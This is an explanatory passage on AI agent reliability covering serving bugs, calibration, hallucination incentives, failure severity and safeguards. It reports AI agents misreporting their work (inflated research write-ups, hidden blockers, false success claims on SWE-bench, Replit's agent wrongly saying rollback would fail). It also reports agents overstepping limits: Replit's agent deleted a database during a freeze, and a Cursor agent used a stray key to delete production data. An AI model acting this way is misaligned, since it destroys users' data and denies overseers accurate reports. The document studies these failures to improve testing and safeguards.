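The second bug was a faulty setting introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code came back with obvious syntax errors. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the problem until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

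The history of the third bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, thought they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The errors appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It did not publish the share of requests affected by the second or third bug.

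Anthropic runs benchmarks and tries new software on a small group first, but neither caught the three bugs in time. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the decline in Claude's responses partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

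Average scores can easily miss such bugs. A bug that ruined 0.8% of requests would lower the average by at most 0.8 points, but a customer whose messages kept going to the wrong server would have had a much worse experience than that small drop reflects. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. Its report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), identified several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and its accuracy fell with each further summary in the same session. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions.

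That investigation seems to have missed a fault in version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who writes as johnzfitch, attributes the fault to a change in the program's start-up code. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onward and had seen no decline in performance. It fixed the fault only in January 2026, after johnzfitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce it.

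Claude Code deteriorated again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes to the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. None of these changes altered the model itself, unlike OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made that model too flattering. Customers who used the API directly were unaffected.

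The first change was deliberate, and a notice in the product explained it, but most users kept the new default. The other two got past Anthropic's checks. The memory bug went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff, many of whom were running a different build. Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the word limit, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests after the complaints. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), and many were angry that the company had at first seemed to blame them.

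Such incidents have continued. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an investigation titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which covered three of the ways customers' software connects to its models. OpenAI gave no cause in its first notice.

### When a better model breaks a product

A model can improve on average and still do worse at the tasks a business depends on. Suppose a new model correctly handles 80 of an airline's 1,000 daily requests that the old one got wrong, but fails on 30 that the old one always got right. Accuracy rises by five percentage points. But staff were already dealing with the 80 and had no reason to check the 30, so 30 customers a day are left with a mistake until the airline notices.

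Products also contain many adjustments to a particular model's habits. A prompt may include a warning against an error that only the old model made, and other software may depend on answers having a certain length or layout. Model developers face this problem with their own products. While adapting Claude Code to Claude Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor, Anthropic added a word limit that proved harmful.

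The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the customer's software requests a specific version of a model, often identified by its release date, instead of the newest one. The customer can then decide when to switch. But pinning keeps only the model constant. It wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's bugs of August 2025, when customers who requested Sonnet 4 received that model but the systems serving it were faulty. Pinning is also temporary, since developers eventually retire old models.

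Customers need regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of tasks after each change to check whether anything has stopped working. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic tests for each part of reliability as well as for accuracy, with an alert when a score changes by more than chance would explain. They also want companies to assess the effect on reliability before making any change, even to a prompt.

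Small declines take a lot of testing to find. By a standard statistical calculation, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% needs about 200 independent runs of each version. For a fall from 90% to 87%, it needs nearly 1,800. Testing needs fewer runs if it concentrates on requests that the old version has never failed in many attempts, since even two or three failures there are strong evidence that something has changed. The company can also send the new version a small share of real requests before switching completely. After its 2026 problems, Anthropic adopted such gradual releases for any change that might make Claude Code less capable, along with a wider set of tests for each model. A customer has to keep testing after the switch, because the servers behind a pinned model can change on any day.

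## Predicting when a system will fail

Staff could recognise group bookings as risky requests for the first airline agent. When staff can't recognise a risky request themselves, they need a warning from the agent. The simplest warning is a confidence figure, the agent's estimate of the chance that it got the task right.

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence discriminates if it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. An agent can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, if it gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust.

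Rabanser and colleagues measure both calibration and discrimination. For calibration, they sort an agent's answers into ten bands by confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each band. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and subtract the result from 1. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. An agent that chose its confidence at random would score about 0.5 for discrimination.

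The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, so Princeton subtracts it from 1 to match its other metrics. An agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. The table compares two agents that each get 70% of their tasks right:

| | Always says 70% | Says 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
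|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The second agent is less well calibrated, because the answers it gives with 95% confidence are always right and those it gives with 30% confidence are always wrong, but it is far more useful.

The Brier score also improves with accuracy alone. An agent that always states its average success rate would score 0.75 if that rate were 50% and 0.91 if it were 90%, though in neither case could it predict which tasks it would fail. Princeton uses this score as its whole measure of predictability, so the formula itself produces some of the rise in overall reliability among more accurate models.

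### Sending doubtful tasks to a person

Suppose an agent fails on 10 of 100 tasks, and the airline sends the 20 tasks with the lowest confidence to its staff. If those 20 contain 8 of the failures, the other 80 contain only 2, so the agent is right on 97.5% of them. If confidence is unrelated to failure, the 20 will contain about 2 failures, and the agent will be right on about 90% of the other 80. The staff check 20 tasks in both cases, but they catch about four times as many errors in the first.

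The first case corresponds to a discrimination score of about 0.83, if the agent's ranking is random within each of the two groups. Calibration doesn't affect which tasks go to staff, because the airline uses only the order of the tasks. If the agent lowered every figure by ten points, staff would still get the same 20 tasks.

Calibration matters when a company sets a fixed threshold. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that automatically blocks any code change when a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident that it contains a bug. If the agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time, the rule blocks dozens of good changes. The team can fix this fairly easily once it has enough past results, by treating the agent's "90%" as 55%. Such a conversion doesn't help if the agent reports 70% every time, because its scores don't distinguish the changes that are likely to contain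 bugs from the rest.

### How well agents judge their own work

In the Princeton tests, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. It could see the full record of its work and was prompted to consider any errors it had encountered and anything unclear in the task. Other methods include reading the model's token probabilities, training a separate program to predict failures, and asking a second model to judge. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because customers of the leading models usually can't see the probabilities, and the other methods need labelled examples or add cost and delay.

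A τ-bench agent gives its rating after the refund has gone through, which is too late for some purposes. An airline that wanted staff to handle doubtful refunds would have to hold each refund until the agent had rated it.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of newer Claude models comes closest to their actual success rates on both benchmarks. The Princeton group suggests that developers have become better at reducing overconfidence in the later stages of training. Part of the gain could also come from accuracy rising to match the models' high confidence. If an agent always reported 90% confidence, its calibration score would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as its success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

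Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Models have become better at estimating how often they fail on GAIA, but not at identifying which tasks they have failed. Rabanser and colleagues again point to τ-bench's fixed set of tools, and add that the simulated customer's replies may help the agent tell whether it succeeded. On the open web, an agent can find a wrong answer without seeing any sign that it is wrong.

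Agents' confidence is currently more informative on GAIA, where it has stopped improving, than on τ-bench. On τ-bench, all the agents are still severely overconfident, and setting aside the tasks they are least sure of improves most agents' accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 do modestly better. On GAIA, most agents' confidence is of some use, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 do particularly well, though Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident. An airline that relied on the τ-bench trend could therefore easily expect too much.

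The τ-bench figures are based on very few failures. GPT-5.5 seems to have failed only about 16 runs, spread over seven or eight tasks, so high confidence on a single failed task could change its score considerably. Errors in the answer key also distort the results, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if it is marked wrong. When the Princeton group dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability, mostly because calibration improved.

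### Hallucination and the incentive to guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. It makes failures hard to predict because the false answer looks like a true one. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot replied, with no sign of doubt, that he could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was not the airline's policy. He bought a full-price ticket, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him damages.

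*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can only guess it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that a model that predicts text well would produce some falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

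The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also gives a more general bound by comparing the task of writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. A pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, apart from small corrections.

These results don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. According to the second part of the explanation, the problem survives this further training because of how models are tested.

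Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a passable answer that contained a falsehood.

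They propose that mainstream tests should subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. In the example, the guessing model's score drops from 64 to 28 with a 1-point penalty and to −44 with a 3-point penalty, while the cautious model's score stays at 60.

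The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and the paper calls its proof trivial. The tests' effect on how models behave is less certain, because developers don't have to train a model on the scores they publish, and the paper includes no experiment that measures whether a model guesses less when the grading changes. The paper shows that existing tests give developers a reason to tolerate guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive.

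A penalty also helps only if the model can already distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, since better grading can't create that ability. A model with the same confidence in every answer could respond to a penalty only by answering everything or answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity carries some information about whether their answers are right, and training can probably use that information.

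Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their scheme treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it doesn't account for a model that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks the user a question. It also doesn't cover questions that the model misunderstands because the user left something out. They accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm in each use, but think it impractical to tailor penalties this way in a general test. Stating the threshold at least lets one model do well at every level of caution. They add that letting models search for facts reduces hallucination, but a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing.

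Some evaluators have since begun to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included a test that does this in version 4.0 of its main index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the same revision removed three older tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The company also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

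### Hallucination rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and scores zero for declining to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted). The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers are false.

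Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test appeared in November 2025. The top net score it listed in spring 2026 was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By early autumn, it listed GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 44, and the latest leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 67. The table shows three models for which Artificial Analysis gives both the net score and the accuracy. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and from that an approximate hallucination rate.

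| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong (implied) | Hallucination rate (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, early autumn 2026 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The last row uses a revised question set, introduced in October 2026. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table suggests. Models do about equally well on the published and unpublished questions, so they probably have not simply memorised the published ones.

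Claude Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 and guesses less often on the rest. It still seems to give a wrong answer to more than half of those, and about 13% of its definite answers are wrong.

Two other models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4% at particular settings. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. In an earlier version of the ranking, another very small model was first, with 1%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining nearly all of them, so the rate is not very informative without the model's accuracy.

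The choice of penalty can also change which model scores best. A hypothetical model that answered 50% of the questions correctly and had the Gemini models' 4% hallucination rate would give 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a net score of 48 against Claude Fable 5.2's 67. But about 96% of its definite answers would be right, compared with 87% of Fable's. With the 9-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold, the hypothetical model would score 32 and Fable about −29, though Fable might decline more questions if the instructions stated that penalty. A company whose staff check every answer may prefer the model that answers more questions correctly, while one that sends answers straight to customers may prefer the model that is wrong less often.

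Developers also publish their own figures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't be compared with those from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely to misstate its own abilities and tools. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, both statements may well describe the same test. If so, the benchmark measures what the model tells users about itself rather than what it knows about the world.

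### When agents misreport their own work

When an agent finishes a job, it normally tells its user in a short report that the work is done or that something went wrong. This report is a crude statement of confidence, and users often act on it without looking further, especially when the job was long.

AI models' reports of their own work can be unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, which the agents had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated what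 they had achieved.

That was a single, hard research problem. Failing to report problems is a more ordinary fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". The instructions OpenAI gives the models in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the models in their own software may need to write similar instructions.

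Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported a related problem. Some early testers found that the models stopped before completing a task, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had probably missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better.

The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe applies here too. In SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks they examined, a model has to repair software so that it passes a set of tests. A model that admits it couldn't find the bug gets zero. One that submits a bad repair and calls it finished usually gets zero too, but it has a chance of passing by luck. If the grader relies on the agent's own account, a false claim of success can earn full marks, which is one of several ways a model can cheat on an evaluation.

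A misreported failure harms the user more than an admitted one. If an agent tells the airline that it couldn't book a flight, an employee can book it, and the airline has lost a few minutes and whatever the attempt cost. If the agent reports that it booked the flight when it didn't, the customer may find out at the airport. By then the flight may be full, and the customer may have paid for a hotel. In longer projects, other people and agents build on the false result, and someone has to redo their work too.

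False reports also make the true ones less useful. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of an airline's 1,000 daily requests. If it reports all 100 failures, staff can handle those and leave the other 900 requests alone. If it reports 80 and marks the other 20 as done, the airline has 920 reports of success and no way to tell which 20 are false. Staff would have to check 46 reports, on average, to find each failure. An agent that failed on only 50 requests but reported those as done would have a higher success rate than one that failed on 100 and reported every failure, but it would leave 50 more customers without what they asked for.

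Running a task several times can expose some of these failures without the agent's help. If an agent gives three different answers to the same question, at least two are wrong or incomplete. This catches failures that vary between runs, but it misses mistakes the agent makes every time, and it multiplies the cost of each task. Where possible, checking the result itself is more direct than checking the agent's report. Ordinary software can search the airline's database for the reservation, as the τ-bench grader does. A research write-up is much harder to check, because someone may have to read the code and rerun the experiments.

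## The severity of failures

A failure can do damage even when the agent reports it honestly, and the damage varies enormously. A success rate leaves this out because it counts every failed task the same. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage a company's files, each with 80% accuracy. An employee can fix the first agent's mistakes in seconds, while the second permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

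The usual way to combine frequency and harm is to multiply them:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues take this formula from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick on the definition of risk. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, a violation is a breach of a rule the agent should follow. The formula works for any kind of failure, and when severity is measured in dollars, the result is an expected loss.

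Suppose an airline uses one agent to assign seats and another to issue refunds. The seat agent fails on 10% of its tasks, and each failure costs the airline a $5 voucher. Its expected loss is 0.10 × $5, or $0.50 a task. The refund agent fails on only 1% of its tasks, and most failures cost almost nothing. But one failure in a hundred costs $100,000, because the agent refunds all 200 passengers on a flight that is going ahead. The expected loss from those failures alone is 0.01 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $10 a task.

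The refund agent succeeds more often than the seat agent, 99% of the time against 90%, but loses at least twenty times as much money per task on average. At 1,000 tasks a day, the seat agent costs the airline about $500 a day. The refund agent costs almost nothing on most days and $100,000 about once every ten days. In a test of 500 tasks, the refund agent would have a 95% chance of making no expensive mistake.

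Expected loss treats one loss of $100,000 as equal to 20,000 losses of $5, which is reasonable for a large airline but not for a small company that the single loss would bankrupt. It is also hard to calculate for harms that have no agreed price, such as an injury or a leak of medical records.

### The Princeton severity scores

GPT-4o checked the Princeton runs on τ-bench for breaches of four rules. The agent had to make only changes the customer had authorised, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and follow the airline's policies when customers pleaded, threatened to complain or claimed special authority.

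A breach counts as a failure even if it does no harm. If a caller volunteers a booking reference and the agent skips the identity check, the caller may well be the account holder, but the next caller could have guessed the reference.

GPT-4o also rated severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted its ratings into weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high). Only the worst breach in each task counts. If an agent broke a rule in 10% of its tasks and those breaches had an average weight of 0.5, it would have a risk of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.95.

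Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable models from each developer did best. Most of the remaining breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. Some apparent breaches may have been caused by the test itself, since nearly every agent's safety score rose when the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks.

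The weights understate the differences between failures. A high-severity breach counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the refund agent's worst failure costs 20,000 times as much as a misassigned seat. If every failure in the airline example were a breach, with a high weight for the $100,000 mistakes and a low weight for the rest, the seat agent's safety score would be 0.975 and the refund agent's 0.997. The agent that loses far more money would look safer.

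Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton keep the safety score out of their overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average, and an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks could still score 0.99. For a company worried about catastrophes, the number of high-severity breaches is more informative than this average, and they also report breaches by severity.

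### Four documented failures

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In 2024, reporters found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, shops could refuse cash, and employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city kept the chatbot online, warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice, and seems to have limited the questions it would answer.

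The city's technology office later put the chatbot's accuracy at over 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, and found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. None of these percentages separates harmless failures, such as refusing to discuss rubbish collection, from harmful ones, such as wrong advice about tenants that could land a landlord in court. The chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. The cost to businesses that followed its advice is unknown.

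OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a cheaper mistake in February 2025. Columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery sites where he had saved his credit cards. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes walking away from his computer and then getting an alert from his card company. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68.

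OpenAI required Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company admitted it had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was introducing stricter confirmation requirements. Its later ChatGPT agent also asks permission before buying anything, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, wiping records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work in this case.

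That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the data would have been permanently lost. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

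The most serious of the four cases happened on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. He had given the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in his account at Railway, his hosting company. The agent used the key to delete the volume, which held the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds.

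The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to those commands, and it keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

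When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Models write such explanations after the fact, so they may not be accurate. The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that instruction didn't cover deleting a disk. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

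### Showing that severe failures are rare

These cases can't show how often agents do serious damage. Journalists don't report on the tasks that agents complete without incident, and some companies probably don't disclose their losses. Estimating a rate requires a count of all tasks, including those that went well.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic tests could have exposed the New York, Operator and Replit problems before release. Their argument is plausible for New York, where reporters found errors by asking fairly ordinary questions. It is less convincing for a failure that happens once in several thousand tasks, because a test of typical size would probably miss it.

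If n independent runs produce no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe failures is about 3/n, which determines how large a test needs to be. At a failure rate p, the chance of no severe failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3 at the bound.

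| Runs without a severe failure | 95% upper bound | What the bound allows at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 23 a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 2.7 years |

So an agent that completes 500 test runs without a severe failure, far more runs than most companies would do by hand, could still have six severe failures a day. The airline would need 30,000 clean runs to show that an agent's expensive mistakes are rarer than the refund agent's. A single severe failure during the test raises the upper bound on the severe failure rate to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1% for 500 runs.

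The bound also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 100 tasks five times each gives 500 runs but only 100 different situations in which something could go wrong. The PocketOS deletion needed a credential mismatch and a stray key with too many permissions. An agent could pass any number of tests in an environment with no such key. Planting one is a good way to discover failures, but the failure rate in those tests won't match the rate in normal work. An attacker can also create the rare situation deliberately. A new version of the model weakens the evidence from all earlier runs.

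A small test reveals more if it also counts breaches that cause no harm. Skipped identity checks are much more common than stolen accounts, so a few hundred runs may be enough to show whether an agent skips them. The number of skipped checks doesn't measure the rate of serious harm, but an agent that often skips them is unfit to handle accounts alone.

By the same rule, a type of aircraft would have to fly 3 billion hours without a catastrophe to prove, through flying alone, that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. That would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers instead measure how often components fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

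An airline could try this by having a second model approve the agent's refunds, but the calculation works only if the two models make mistakes independently. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models often share training data and fail in similar ways, so the second model might approve a refund it should stop. Ordinary software that checks whether a flight has been cancelled is likely to fail for different reasons, so it is a better check on the agent.

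### Limiting the damage

A company can also reduce risk by making failures less harmful, even if the model makes as many mistakes. Suppose the airline's payment software stops the refund agent once it has paid out $5,000 for any one flight. The $100,000 mistake then costs $5,000, and the expected loss from such mistakes falls from $10 a task to $0.50. A limit on each refund wouldn't achieve this, because the $100,000 consists of 200 ordinary refunds of $500. But the per-flight limit delays valid refunds when a storm really does cancel a flight. The agent pays ten passengers and stops, and the other 190 have to wait for staff on one of their busiest days.

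Narrow permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A key that worked only for the staging environment couldn't have touched the live database, whatever the agent decided to do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no such keys. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the option wasn't obvious when creating a key and that the easiest route gave too much access. Restrictions also have to cover every key the agent can find, including those its user didn't give it. They take time to set up, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs must stop and wait for someone to grant it.

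Replit's separation of databases applies the same idea. An agent that works on a copy can't destroy the original, but it also can't directly repair a fault in the live database. Someone has to apply the repair there, and the copy may lack the record that caused the fault.

Backups limit data loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. PocketOS could at first restore only a three-month-old copy, so it temporarily lost three months of bookings. A nightly backup stored where the agent couldn't access it would have reduced that to a day's bookings at most. Frequent backups cost money, and a business may be unable to operate while it restores one. Backups also can't undo an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

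Making an action reversible usually means delaying its final effect, as Railway now does with deletions. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but an airline might not discover a wrong refund for weeks. Delays are also a problem when a company needs to act quickly, for instance to remove a file it published by accident. Some actions, such as delivering eggs, soon become impossible to reverse.

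When an action can't be undone, the remaining option is to ask a person first. Asking removes some of the reason for having an agent, as Futurism remarked when OpenAI released Operator. Fowler found the agent's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations, even without extra confirmations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking more readily when an action is important or hard to reverse, so an agent might search for eggs freely but need approval to buy them. The agent shouldn't be able to skip this approval. Operator already had a rule about asking, but the shop accepted the order without any sign that Fowler had agreed. If his bank had required a code from his phone, the purchase would have stopped there.

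None of these measures would have helped much in New York, where the chatbot only gave advice and any harm came from people who followed it. The city could limit the damage only by warning users or by having the chatbot answer fewer questions, which would make it less useful. In one weekly report from the summer of 2025, the city's technology office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

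## Reliability over long tasks

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. The agent completes the task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes 82% of such tasks. To complete 95% of them, it could average no more than about one mistake in 390 steps.

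This calculation is too pessimistic about agents that notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line usually gets an error message when it runs the program, and can then correct the line. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 1% after repairs, and the agent completes 82% of the 20-step tasks instead of 36%. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. If they tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding spoils ten steps of the same task, the same number of mistakes ruins fewer tasks.

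An estimate based on an agent's error rate per step can also be too optimistic. Some mistakes, such as booking a flight for the wrong date, produce no error message, and some make later mistakes more likely. The models that Laban and Hayashi tested in conversation kept building on their own wrong answers. So researchers can't predict how an agent will do on a long task from its error rate per step alone, and have to test long tasks directly.

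### How METR measures time horizons

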